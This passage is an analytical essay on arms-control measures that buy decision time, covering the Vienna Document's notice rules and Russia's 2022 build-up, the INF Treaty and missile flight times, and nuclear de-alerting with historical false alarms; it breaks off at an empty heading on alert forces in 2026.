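A government planning an invasion is unlikely to follow this timetable. If it gathers its force in secret, its neighbours have to rely on the quicker procedures. Suppose their satellites find the tanks at noon on a Monday and the neighbours immediately demand both an inspection and an explanation. The reply to the inspection request is due by noon on Tuesday, and inspectors can enter the country by midnight. The explanation is due by noon on Wednesday. If it is unconvincing, all the member states can meet by noon on Friday, when the inspectors should also be finishing their work. The neighbours therefore have either an inspection report or a refusal within the week.

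The attacker's third option is to call the build-up a snap exercise. It then gives notice on the day the troops start moving, and observers need not come for three days, so no observers would be present for an attack on the second day.

A notice rule is useful mainly because it makes an unannounced build-up stronger evidence of an attack. Suppose that one large concentration of troops in 200 is the start of an attack. Without a notice rule, a defender who sees one can only put the chance of attack at 0.5%. Suppose instead that states announce 95% of their harmless concentrations and an attacker announces nothing. Only about ten of the 199 harmless concentrations are then unannounced, so when the defender sees an unannounced one, the chance of attack is about 9%. That is far too low to justify striking first, but it is a good reason to cancel leave and ask for an explanation. If states announce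 only half of their harmless concentrations, the chance is only about 1%.

### How exercises slipped under the limits

Unannounced exercises became normal after the Cold War simply because armies shrank and few exercises still reached the notification threshold of 9,000 troops. Graef (2025), in *From crisis to strategy*, finds that since 2005 most notices under the Vienna Document have been voluntary or have come from a 2012 decision that each state should announce one major exercise below the threshold if it had none above it.

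Then Russia began holding large exercises again. NATO governments accused it of dividing them into smaller parts, some regular and some snap, each with fewer than 13,000 troops. Ian Davis, in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, records both that complaint and Russia's objections to NATO exercises near its borders. The rules made such division easy because they applied to a single activity under a single command, and required notice from the state where it took place. Graef points out that a multinational exercise spread over several countries can therefore stay below the limit in each of them, sometimes deliberately. NATO's exercises often cross borders.

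Governments knew about these gaps and did not close them. They have proposed more than a hundred amendments since 2011 and adopted four minor ones. According to Ian Davis, Russia would not agree to modernise the document unless NATO changed its behaviour. NATO members said Russia was exploiting loopholes in the existing text. Some states were also wary of any new limit on their freedom to move troops.

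The treaty on conventional forces had a different problem because it balanced two alliances, one of which dissolved in 1991. Russia stopped implementing the treaty on 12 December 2007, citing American plans for bases in Bulgaria and Romania. The UK Ministry of Defence (2015) explains that it therefore has no Russian figures after that date. Talks on adapting the treaty ended in 2011, and in May 2023 Russia passed a law to leave it. NATO members suspended their participation that November, and Belarus followed in 2024.

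### The build-up around Ukraine

Russia's preparations for its 2022 invasion of Ukraine tested almost every part of the notice rules. Ukraine had already used the query procedure in 2014, when Russian troops were massing in the east. The US mission to the OSCE said Russia failed to give detailed information then as well (quoted in Kyiv Post, *Ukraine triggers risk reduction measure through OSCE*).

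In April 2021 Ukraine asked for a meeting about a new Russian build-up near its border. Russia reportedly stayed away but let Swiss inspectors into two border regions in May. The inspectors' report remains confidential to the member states. Russia then withdrew only part of the force. Thousands more troops arrived in November, and in January 2022 Russia refused Latvia's request for an inspection, reportedly because of Covid-19.

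On 9 February 2022, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus about an exercise it was about to hold with Russia on Belarusian territory. Belarus replied that the exercise was below the reporting threshold, but it took part in talks. In a statement published by OSCE (2022), Lithuania thanked it for its willingness to engage. On 14 February, Belarus and Ukraine agreed to visit each other's exercises. Ten days later, Russian troops attacked Ukraine from Belarus. Partial cooperation of this kind can be worse than no answer if it reassures people who should be worried.

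Ukraine put its own question to Russia on 11 February. Russia did not reply within the 48 hours allowed, but answered on the 14th. Its spokeswoman, quoted in Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*, said that Russia was conducting no significant activity that required notice and would not attend any meetings. Forty-four states attended a consultation that week, but Russia did not.

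All the members were invited to discuss the build-up on 18 February, six days before Russia invaded, but Russia was again absent. The record of that session, the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022), includes Ukraine's estimate that between 126,500 and 150,000 Russian troops were close to its borders and in occupied Crimea, with more than 1,800 tanks. Even the lower figure is fourteen times the threshold for giving notice. Canada told the meeting that Russia had given no prior notice of these movements.

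The rules did help to give warning. More than three months passed between the November deployments and the invasion, and for the last two weeks Russia's refusal to explain itself was on the official record. Ian Davis concludes that the Vienna Document drew attention to the build-up but could not reverse it or prevent the attack. He may give the document too much credit for drawing attention, because satellites had photographed the troops and the United States was already warning of an invasion. The rules added an agreed standard for what Russia should have disclosed, without which Russia could more easily have presented its silence as ordinary military secrecy.

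But the rules could not stop a government that had decided to attack. They imposed no penalty for a missed deadline and gave nobody the power to hold troops in place. They were designed for the danger in Schelling's burglary, where both sides want to prove they are harmless and an inspection lets them do so. A government that intends to attack has nothing to gain from an honest inspection. Georgia in 2008 and Crimea in 2014 had already shown this, and Ian Davis counts both among the wars that the European arrangements failed to prevent.

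Notice rules may have prevented wars by keeping states from mistaking exercises for attacks, though nobody can count wars that did not start. But a defender has to use the time that a warning provides. If its leaders doubt the warning or have no reserves to call up, an extra month may not help much.

### What remains in 2026

The Vienna Document is still formally in place. The OSCE's *Key documents* page still listed the latest version, from 2011, in January 2026. Russia has not left the forum that oversees the document. On 20 May 2026, the Russian Delegation to the Vienna Negotiations on Military Security and Arms Control presented slides there titled *Special Military Operation to Demilitarize and Denazify Ukraine*.

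Very little of this arms control still works between Russia and the West. Russia stopped accepting inspections in January 2022 and, in a letter that Mamul.am dates to 16 January 2023, refused to supply its annual data on its forces. Ukraine has also stopped supplying its data, and EU and NATO members no longer send military inspectors to Russia or Belarus. According to Graef, by March 2025 nobody had used the 48-hour query procedure for three years. Russia has left the treaty on conventional forces and the NATO members have suspended it, so there is no longer an agreed limit on how many tanks Russia or NATO may station near their common border.

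## Removing missiles with short flight times

Storing tanks in a fenced depot could add weeks to the preparations for a land attack, but a nuclear missile on its launcher needs very little preparation. A government may therefore have no more warning of a surprise attack than the missile's flight time. Removing the missiles with the shortest flight times gives leaders longer to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, though only the Soviet side seems to have cared much about the extra minutes of warning.

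### A time budget

Under missile attack, a leader's decision time is whatever remains of the flight time after other people have done their jobs:

decision time = time until the first warhead lands − time to detect, assess, confer and brief − time to send and carry out an order

The last term counts in full only if the leader intends to launch before the warheads land, as in launch on warning. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timetable for the US response to a Russian missile with a flight time of about 30 minutes. The first warheads could land after 27 minutes.

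| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| A satellite detects the launch | 1 |
| Warning teams assess the threat | 3 |
| Staff alert the president and connect advisers | 5 |
| A commander briefs the president | 1 |
| **The president decides** | **7** |
| The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order | 3 |
| Crews check the order and unlock their missiles | 2 |
| The missiles leave their silos | 5 |

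The other steps take 20 minutes, which leaves seven for the president. Those steps take about as long for a fast missile as for a slow one, so any cut in flight time reduces the president's time by about the same amount. Shortening the flight by five minutes, or about a fifth, would leave the president two minutes instead of seven.

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) gives six minutes or less in some high-threat situations, after a briefing of perhaps 30 seconds. Jeffrey Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives two or three minutes at best, and *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives less than ten. The conference with advisers is also unreliable. Blair writes that when launches by North Korea and other countries set off real conferences, the calls often failed to reach key advisers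 in time, and sometimes no adviser joined.

Ground radars, which can confirm the satellite's report, detect the missiles 10 to 15 minutes after launch. This falls within the president's seven minutes, so a president who waited for confirmation could have as little as two minutes left.

If a missile lands in 10 minutes, the same procedure takes 10 minutes too long, and the briefing ends as the warhead arrives. If the staff skip the conference and try only to get an order out before the blast, detection, assessment, briefing and transmission take eight minutes, leaving two minutes for the decision. Submarines could still carry out such an order, since in Blair's timetable they begin firing after the first Russian warheads have landed.

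Missiles with short flight times are most dangerous to leaders and their communications. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, calls an attack on the national leadership the most worrisome threat to decision time. It adds that a president can always decline to fire. Faster software might shorten the assessment of an attack, but Shanahan thinks the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025).

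### A missile that might reach Moscow

The dispute that led to the 1987 treaty began with the SS-20, a Soviet missile that took less time to prepare for launch than its predecessors. The older SS-4 and SS-5, which threatened Western Europe, used liquid fuel and were slow to get ready. NATO hoped to see the preparations and destroy the missiles before launch, according to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012). In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing the older missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile, used solid fuel and could carry three warheads up to 5,000 kilometres.

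NATO decided in December 1979 to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe unless negotiations removed the need for them. Of these, 464 were cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that fly about as fast as an airliner. The other 108 were Pershing II ballistic missiles, all to be based in West Germany. They could reach the western Soviet Union in minutes rather than hours.

The CIA's internal memo *Answer on Pershing II* (1982) estimated that sites on the Polish–Soviet border could first detect the missile 8 to 10 minutes before impact, and called that much warning essentially useless. The American procedure takes nine minutes from first detection to the end of the briefing. Soviet procedures surely differed, but a Soviet leader with equally quick staff would have had at most about a minute to decide.

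The danger to Moscow depended on the missile's range. American negotiators said the range was no more than 1,800 kilometres, which Bohlen and colleagues say would get the missile from West Germany to the western reaches of Moscow. Soviet negotiators said it was 2,400 kilometres, enough to hit any command post in the city. They had some reason for suspicion, because the CIA memo notes that the Soviets knew the manufacturer had originally claimed a potential range of 2,500 kilometres.

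Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* finds that Soviet leaders saw the Pershing II as the ultimate weapon for decapitation, a strike that kills a country's leaders before they can order a response. Mikhail Gorbachev called the missiles "a gun pressed to our temple". American specialists, including the diplomat Jack Matlock and the CIA analyst Douglas MacEachin, doubted that the missile had the range or accuracy for this, but Soviet leaders never believed them.

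### Whether time was the purpose

Short flight times hardly mattered to Western governments. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, warned in 1977 that the SS-20 was increasing the Soviet advantage in nuclear forces in Europe. Officials in Washington did not find the SS-20 particularly threatening, and agreed to new missiles largely to reassure their allies. They included cruise missiles partly because West Germany refused to be the only country hosting the new weapons.

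Ronald Reagan's 1981 proposal to scrap the whole class of intermediate-range missiles on both sides was popular in Europe, and some of its backers in Washington seem to have liked it because they expected the Soviets to refuse. His administration did worry about speed in the separate talks on long-range weapons, where, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), it gave priority to limiting missiles that could quickly destroy silos.

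Soviet bargaining is better evidence that the Soviets were concerned with time. In November 1983, Soviet negotiators ignored the arrival of the first cruise missiles in Britain but walked out of the talks when the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany. In 1985 and 1986, they suggested that the United States might keep about 100 warheads in Europe if all of them were on cruise missiles.

According to the CIA memo, the public complaints about range and flight time were partly a cover for the worry that the Pershing II was accurate and powerful enough to destroy buried command centres. But the cruise missiles were also extremely accurate and flew farther, so it is hard to explain why Soviet negotiators preferred them to the Pershing II unless speed mattered.

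An earlier episode suggests that protecting decision time was not the Soviet Union's first priority. In the summer of 1982, the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, privately offered his Soviet counterpart a deal during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, and the American ones would carry only cruise missiles. The United States would have had 300 warheads, all on slow missiles, to the Soviet Union's 225. Officials in the Pentagon opposed the deal, and Moscow did not support it either. It would have kept fast American missiles out of Europe, but Soviet leaders probably hoped that Western protesters would keep out all the American missiles without any Soviet concessions.

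After 1985 the reasons for the INF Treaty were increasingly political. Gorbachev wanted calmer relations with the West so that he could reform the Soviet economy, and Greiner's *The INF Treaty in Perspective* credits the treaty to the trust that grew between him and Reagan. Gorbachev even gave up the Oka, a new missile tested to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. His defence minister called this concession a "state crime", and it gave Soviet leaders no extra time to decide how to respond to an attack.

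More time to decide was one of several Soviet aims in the INF Treaty, but for NATO it was a by-product. The treaty gave more time to governments in Moscow and Western Europe but not to the American president, because the SS-20 could not reach Washington from Soviet territory. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that two rivals will each accept a delay in return for one from the other.

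### Missiles that inspectors could count

Inspectors cannot observe a missile's flight time, and the two governments never agreed on the Pershing II's range. The treaty avoided both problems by eliminating every missile of the listed types. Inspectors can identify a Pershing II by its known length and diameter, without knowing how far it flies.

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two governments told each other how many missiles and launchers they had at each base. Inspectors checked those figures, watched the missiles being destroyed, and monitored the gates of two factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

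The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a practically identical first stage, and the same factory made both. Bohlen and colleagues write that this came out only in the last weeks of the negotiations, and would have wrecked the treaty if the two sides had not agreed on how to inspect for it.

Destroying the missiles also made the delay last. A government can instantly break a promise to wait, but rebuilding a class of missiles takes years of testing and production, and rivals can watch much of that work.

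### Low trajectories and patrol areas

The treaty did not cover missiles at sea, and a submarine can shorten a missile's flight by moving closer to the target. Blair gives a flight time of 15 minutes for missiles launched from submarines off the American coast. A depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than usual, could shorten the flight further, but it uses more energy, heats the warhead more and makes it less accurate.

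The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) found no sign that the Soviet Union had ever flown a submarine missile on a flattened path. One of the main Soviet types took about 13 minutes to cover 2,300 kilometres, its shortest practical range. It had to sight a star to correct its course, so even on a flatter path it would have needed more than nine minutes. The agency thought the necessary changes would be prohibitively large, and that Soviet commanders who wanted shorter flight times would be more likely to move a few submarines closer.

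In *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated that existing American and former Soviet missiles, flying on low paths, could attack bomber bases from up to about 2,000 kilometres away quickly enough to threaten the bombers before they escaped. They proposed limiting how low a missile could fly in tests and banning the development of faster boosters and manoeuvring warheads.

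The proposal was clever because it restricted tests, which other countries can see. The CIA had been highly confident that it would detect such tests and recognise their purpose. A commander is unlikely to rely on an untested flight path for a surprise attack. Even so, governments never agreed to the limits.

Keeping submarines far from an enemy's coast would lengthen their missiles' flight times, but limits on where they could patrol got no further than discussions and proposals. American and Soviet officials discussed zones of restricted naval operations in the late 1970s, according to a critical account by the Naval Submarine League, and Gorbachev proposed limits on naval activity in northern waters in 1987. To verify such limits, each government would need to know where its rival's submarines were, and it could also use that information to sink them.

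### The treaty's end and the missiles' return

The treaty bound only Russia and the United States, which Chekov (2024) lists among its most disputed features. China was free to build the missiles the two countries had given up. Russian officials had threatened to leave unless other countries joined, but the United States left first. It accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew on 2 August 2019, ending the treaty. The disputed missile was slow, but the treaty's limits applied to range rather than speed.

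By 2023 China had tested the DF-17, a medium-range missile with a gliding warhead that can be nuclear or conventional, and the US Army was developing a gliding weapon with the Navy. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) reports a fear that a conventional strike with such weapons could look like the start of a nuclear one. A leader with very little time to decide would then have to spend some of it guessing whether the incoming warhead was nuclear. Klare found no established forum in which China, Russia and the United States could discuss limits.

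In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, carrying an inert payload, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry up to six nuclear warheads about 3,500 kilometres, according to *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025), which used satellite images to identify a likely base near Krichev, in Belarus. *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Ukraine's intelligence chief said in September 2026 that units of an Oreshnik brigade were in Belarus. Belarus's foreign minister blamed the deployment on the European Union's militarisation, according to *Размещение «Орешника» в Белоруссии* (Lenta.ru, 2026). European governments are building their own long-range missiles, most of them due from 2027, according to *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if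 attacked* (YAC News, 2026).

Krichev is about 2,150 kilometres from London. A ballistic missile that flew like the Soviet submarine missile of 1982 would cover that distance in 12 or 13 minutes. If British staff could match the stripped-down eight-minute procedure, the prime minister would have four or five minutes left to decide.

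## Taking nuclear forces off alert

De-alerting makes a country's own missiles slower to launch, whereas longer flight times give its leader more time before an enemy's first warhead lands. If a missile takes a day to prepare, it can't be launched before an incoming attack lands, so the leader gains nothing by deciding within four minutes and can wait for better evidence. This assumes that enough weapons would survive the attack to retaliate with, and most of the argument over de-alerting is about that assumption.

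De-alerting is the closest precedent for a delay on AI-enabled targeting, because it keeps the weapons in service and slows only the process of using them. Governments have taken many such steps since 1991, though mostly with weapons they no longer much wanted.

### Four false alarms

Launch on warning relies on sensors, computers and the people who read them. At least four times between 1979 and 1995, they raised a false alarm of an attack.

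On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into the live warning computers at the headquarters of North American air defence in Colorado, and screens there showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no sign of an attack, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes, twice as long as the timetable in the previous section allows for assessing an attack.

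On 3 June 1980, American displays showed incoming missiles, and the number kept changing for no apparent reason. Bomber crews started their engines. But command posts had different figures and the sensors detected no missiles, so officers judged the alarm false before it reached the president. A faulty 46-cent computer chip had caused it.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check. New warning satellites reported one American missile and then four more, which would have landed within about half an hour. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to report before ground radars could have detected any missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles and he didn't much trust the new system. Sunlight on high clouds had probably looked like rocket flames to the satellites' sensors.

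On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could have hit Moscow in perhaps 10 to 15 minutes. The rocket was a research rocket studying the northern lights, but Norway's advance notice had not been passed to the radar crews. The alarm reached Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The crews kept tracking the rocket until they could see that it would land well away from Russia.

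In 1979 and 1980 the officers could check a second source, and in 1995 they had time to keep watching, but Petrov could do neither. His reasoning was sensible, but it was a guess about American war plans, and another officer might have passed the alarm on as real. Nobody ordered a launch in any of these four cases, as defenders of alert forces can fairly point out, but that is weak evidence of how safe the system was. Even if each alarm had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the world would have had about a two-in-three chance of getting through all four.

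Karas (2001) raises the most serious doubt about whether de-alerting would help, in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. He argues that a false alarm is most likely to start a war during an international crisis, when governments might well have already put their de-alerted weapons back on alert. De-alerting would therefore protect best against false alarms outside a crisis. That protection is still worth having, since neither the American alarms nor the Norwegian one came during a confrontation with Moscow.

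Officials have described launch on warning in different ways. William Cohen, the US defense secretary, wrote in 1998 that the United States would not rely on it, but that an enemy could never be sure of that. Igor Sergeyev, about to become Russia's defence minister, said more bluntly in 1997 that two-thirds of the missile force stood in constant readiness to launch within tens of seconds, and that it had over 90% of the job of striking back while enemy missiles were still in the air. According to Karas, Russia leaned this way because its submarines in port and its mobile missiles in their garages were easy to destroy, and because many of its silo missiles carried several warheads, which a single hit would destroy together.

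### How to slow a missile down

In 2012, most American silo missiles could launch within five minutes of a president's order, and submarines on alert could fire within 15, according to *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. Crews can lengthen these times in several ways. The delays below for bombers, submarines, stored warheads and the B-1B are based on that study, and the other two are rough estimates.

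| Measure | What crews must do to reverse it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Open a safing switch in each silo, so that the missile's motor cannot ignite | Visit every silo | Hours for one missile, about a day for a force |
| Take the weapons off bombers | Load them again from storage | Up to a few days |
| Keep submarines out of range or their missiles unready | Sail to a patrol area and prepare the missiles | A few days |
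| Remove guidance units | Refit and test one in each missile | About a day for one missile, weeks for a force |
| Store warheads away from missiles | Transport and refit each one | Days to weeks |
| Withdraw an aircraft type from nuclear duty | Restore equipment and retrain crews | Six months for the American B-1B |

Each measure affects both how soon the first missiles are ready (latency) and how many can be readied per day (throughput). Suppose a country has removed the guidance units from 400 missiles and has 20 crews, each able to refit one missile a day. Refitting the whole force takes 20 days, but the first 20 missiles are ready after one. Twenty missiles may be enough to do terrible damage, so the time needed to refit the whole force can overstate how long the measure would delay such an attack.

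Some countries kept their entire nuclear arsenals slow to launch. In 2012 Kristensen and McKinzie believed that China, India and Pakistan all stored their warheads apart from their missiles. India and Pakistan are bitter rivals and share a border, so a state can accept such a delay even when its neighbour is hostile.

NATO reduced the readiness of its nuclear-capable fighter aircraft without moving all their bombs. It measured that readiness in minutes during the Cold War, in weeks from 1995 and in months from 2002. At several bases, the bombs stayed in vaults a few metres below the aircraft. Most of the delay therefore came from relaxed plans and training, which are much harder for a rival to observe than an empty vault.

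### Three weeks in September 1991

The largest de-alerting in history took three weeks to prepare. On 5 September 1991, two weeks after hardliners in Moscow failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush asked his advisers to propose dramatic steps on nuclear arms. According to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2012), Bush and his team worried about who controlled the Soviet weapons and expected Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to become independent with warheads on their soil.

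Bush announced the measures on television on 27 September. The next day his defense secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered 280 bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles to stand down. Crews at Grand Forks in North Dakota taxied their B-1 bombers away from the alert area. By evening no American bomber was on alert, for the first time in more than 30 years.

Gorbachev replied on 5 October, as an American team was arriving in Moscow to urge him to respond. He took 503 long-range missiles off alert, including 134 with multiple warheads. He promised to keep the rail-mobile missiles in their garrisons and to withdraw submarines from service. He also took Soviet bombers off alert, though this changed nothing because they were not routinely on alert.

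The two countries had negotiated for almost ten years over START, the treaty on long-range weapons they signed that July. The initiatives moved faster partly because so few people were involved. A small group of officers drafted them in days, without the State Department's arms control staff. CIA experts supplied figures on Soviet forces without learning what they were for.

The officers at first wanted to hold some weapons back to trade with the Soviet Union. This is normal practice in arms control, and it gives each side a reason to keep weapons it doesn't need until the other gives something up in return. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told them to propose steps the United States could take at once. Most of the measures did not depend on a Soviet reply, so they required no bargaining or agreement on inspections.

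The United States also gave up little by taking these steps. START already required it to scrap the Minuteman IIs, and Koch calls standing them down "purely symbolic". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts* reported that only 40 of the 280 bombers had been on short-notice alert at any one time. The package eliminated nearly 3,000 weapons, mostly short-range, but about two-thirds of these were obsolete and due for retirement. Cheney warned that the United States could reverse many of the steps within 24 hours.

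Bush said he was standing down the bombers to reduce tensions, and the measures also saved money and encouraged Moscow to secure its warheads. Giving leaders more time to decide was not the main aim. Bombers had never put much pressure on a president to decide quickly, because they take hours to reach their targets and he can recall them. Most of the weapons that did create this pressure stayed on alert, including 500 Minuteman III missiles and 50 ten-warhead MX missiles.

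One of Bush's requests could have made a crisis worse. He asked the Soviet Union to keep its mobile missiles in their garrisons, where he said they would be safer. They would have been safer from theft, but an American attack could have destroyed them much more easily there than in the forest, so a Soviet leader would have had more reason to launch them early. Gorbachev agreed to keep the rail-mobile missiles in garrison but made no promise about the road-mobile ones.

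Colin Powell warned in 1989 that putting nuclear weapons back on ships during a crisis could send an exaggerated signal. Two years later he oversaw their removal from the entire surface fleet. Kristensen and McKinzie observe that none of the steps taken since 1991 has proved destabilising. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the danger critics describe would appear only if governments had to reverse the steps during a grave crisis.

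The initiatives were informal, which made them quick but hard to enforce. The two governments exchanged detailed progress reports at first, but Russia's grew less informative and the exchange eventually stopped. Some Russian officials have since denied that the promises are still binding. The Soviet pledge to put warheads in "central storage" was also unclear. It seems to have meant only that a different branch of the defence ministry was in charge of them, though many Americans thought it meant storing them at a few distant sites.

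### Aiming at the sea

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries. From then on, an American missile launched by accident would fly to the open ocean. Britain made a similar agreement with Russia a month later, and in 2000 all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty declared that they were targeting no one.

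Detargeting adds almost no delay, because crews can reload the old coordinates within minutes. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, accepted the idea as "an easy-to-reverse action" that had political potential but no effect on war plans. Detargeting could limit the damage from an accidental launch but not from a mistaken decision to launch, because the leader who orders the launch will also supply the targets.

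The next plan would have added a real delay. START II, signed in 1993, required the United States and Russia to give up land-based missiles with multiple warheads. At Helsinki in March 1997, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that the weapons due for elimination would be deactivated by the end of 2003. American officials wanted to do this by removing the warheads.

Karas notes that deactivating a missile and de-alerting it can involve exactly the same work, and the difference is whether the owner expects to need the missile again. He found several de-alerting methods promising for missiles due to be scrapped, because nobody would have to worry about restoring them first. But Russia may have hoped to keep some of these missiles as insurance, since it couldn't build replacements as fast as it wanted. START II never took effect. Russia abandoned it after the United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty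 limiting missile defences, so the deactivation plan lapsed as well.

Britain's 1998 defence review kept one missile submarine on patrol at all times but lengthened its "notice to fire" from a few minutes in the Cold War to several days. The review rejected keeping the submarines in port with their warheads ashore. Ministers thought that sending one to sea during a crisis might look like preparation for war, and that fear of losing the warheads could force a government into hastier decisions.

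This is close to the combination that Schelling wanted, a weapon that is slow to use but very hard to destroy. Britain could adopt it alone because an enemy that can't find the submarine gains nothing from the delay. Its weakness is that outsiders can't check the notice period, because a submarine at several days' notice looks the same from the surface as one at 15 minutes' notice.

### Would de-alerting start a race?

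By the late 1990s, American officials had turned against going further. Ted Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress in 1999 that other countries could not verify many of the proposed measures. He thought the verifiable ones, such as removing warheads, were dangerous because putting the warheads back during a crisis could set off a chain of reactions. Any rule that delays weapons faces this problem, because the changes that inspectors can confirm most easily take a lot of visible work to reverse and so leave a country unready for longest.

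Barack Obama promised as a candidate to work with Russia to take missiles off "hair-trigger alert". But his administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review kept the existing alert levels, concluding that lowering them could give an adversary "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete". The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* argues that missiles that can launch promptly give an attacker less reason to strike, because it can't be sure of hitting them in their silos.

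Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked for the Russian General Staff, and his co-authors reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They argued in *Foreign Affairs* that both countries could greatly reduce alert levels without making a crisis less stable, according to Kristensen's *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations*. The physicist David Wright, who co-authored the proposed limits on low missile trajectories, has also argued that forces able to survive an attack remove the reason to race.

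Kristensen and McKinzie tested an extreme case in which all American and Russian long-range weapons were off alert and one side secretly prepared a surprise attack. They calculated that about 37 Russian or 88 American warheads on silo missiles would survive. According to a Pentagon computer model, 37 Russian warheads could cause more than 115 million casualties in American cities. They concluded that attacking would still be suicidal.

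A simplified example shows why the two camps disagree. Two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, none ready to launch, and each can make ten ready per day. One secretly starts readying its missiles. The other notices after two days, when the first has 20 missiles ready and the second has none. Two warheads aimed at a silo have a 95% chance of destroying the missile inside, and two are enough to destroy a storage depot.

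| How each side keeps its weapons | What the 20 ready missiles can destroy | What the other side has left |
|---|---|---|
| One warhead per missile, all stored in two depots | Both depots, using four warheads | 100 missiles with no warheads |
| One warhead on each missile, with the missiles disabled in their silos | Nine or ten missiles | About 90 missiles and warheads |
| Ten warheads on each missile, with the missiles disabled in their silos | About 95 missiles, using 200 warheads | About five missiles with 50 warheads |
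| One warhead per missile, stored in two depots, and a hidden submarine with 40 more that needs three days to fire | Both depots, but not the submarine | 40 warheads |

The 2010 review is right about the danger of storing warheads in depots. If a country kept all its warheads in two places, a rival could rearm enough missiles in a single day to destroy them. Leaders who suspected that a rival had begun rearming would have to hurry, and the side that rearmed its first few missiles sooner would be tempted to use them.

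The single-warhead missiles in their silos give an attacker very little reason to attack. It would use 20 warheads to destroy nine or ten missiles, and most of the other side's force would survive. It would do no better by waiting, since even 100 ready missiles could destroy only 47 or 48.

Missiles that carry ten warheads each pose the hardest problem. Fifty surviving warheads should deter any leader who is choosing between war and peace. But a leader convinced that the enemy is about to fire is comparing 50 warheads with a thousand, and so still has a strong incentive to act quickly. The same problem affects a smaller example in Kristensen and McKinzie's study, in which each side has only ten such missiles. The attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each missile, and therefore about a 60% chance of destroying all ten (0.95^10). Kristensen and McKinzie reasonably call the other 40% an unacceptable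 risk, but a leader who thinks war is coming anyway might find a 60% chance of escaping retaliation attractive.

The hidden submarine takes three days to fire, but an attacker that destroys both depots can still lose 40 cities to it. Neither side then gains much by moving first or needs to answer an alarm within minutes.

Kristensen and McKinzie also reply that a re-alerting race could already happen. In a crisis, the United States would send more submarines to sea and load its bombers, and Russia would disperse its mobile missiles. This is true, but each side would start today's race with about a thousand ready warheads, so 20 more would make little difference, whereas they would matter much more if the other side had none ready.

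A better argument for taking forces off alert is that it could give leaders time to talk. Kristensen's summary of the study, *New Report*, repeats its line that a race to re-alert lasting three months is much better than one lasting three hours. But leaders would have only as long as the faster side needs to prepare enough weapons to disarm the other, which could be one day even if the full race takes three months.

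When missiles must be launched before an attack destroys them, a faster launch procedure leaves a president more minutes to decide. Keith Payne, an American strategist, was therefore right about these missiles when he argued in 2012 that prompt missiles give a president the most time to think. But if a submarine can safely wait a week to launch, the president has that long to decide. James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command, and his colleagues argued that the missiles on alert severely limit a president's ability to deliberate.

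The critics of the 2010 review have the better case on American forces. The Pentagon reported in 2012 that even a much larger Russian arsenal would have little or no effect on America's ability to retaliate, mainly because of the American submarines at sea. Russia's position was weaker. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that it had only two submarines on alert, and that the United States needed 516 warheads to attack Russia's nuclear forces, while Russia needed 943 to attack America's. A delay of equal length would therefore have weakened Russia more, which may be one reason Russian officials showed no interest in de-alerting.

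Kristensen and McKinzie proposed taking part of each force off alert first. The United States would take two-thirds of its Minuteman IIIs off alert, and Russia all of its older SS-19s, with inspectors monitoring the warheads in storage. That would have left 660 American and 700 Russian warheads on alert, enough that neither side could disarm the other by returning its missiles to alert first. But leaders could still have only minutes to decide whether to launch the missiles that stayed on alert, so the first stage would build trust more than it would lengthen decision time.

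### Alert forces in 2026

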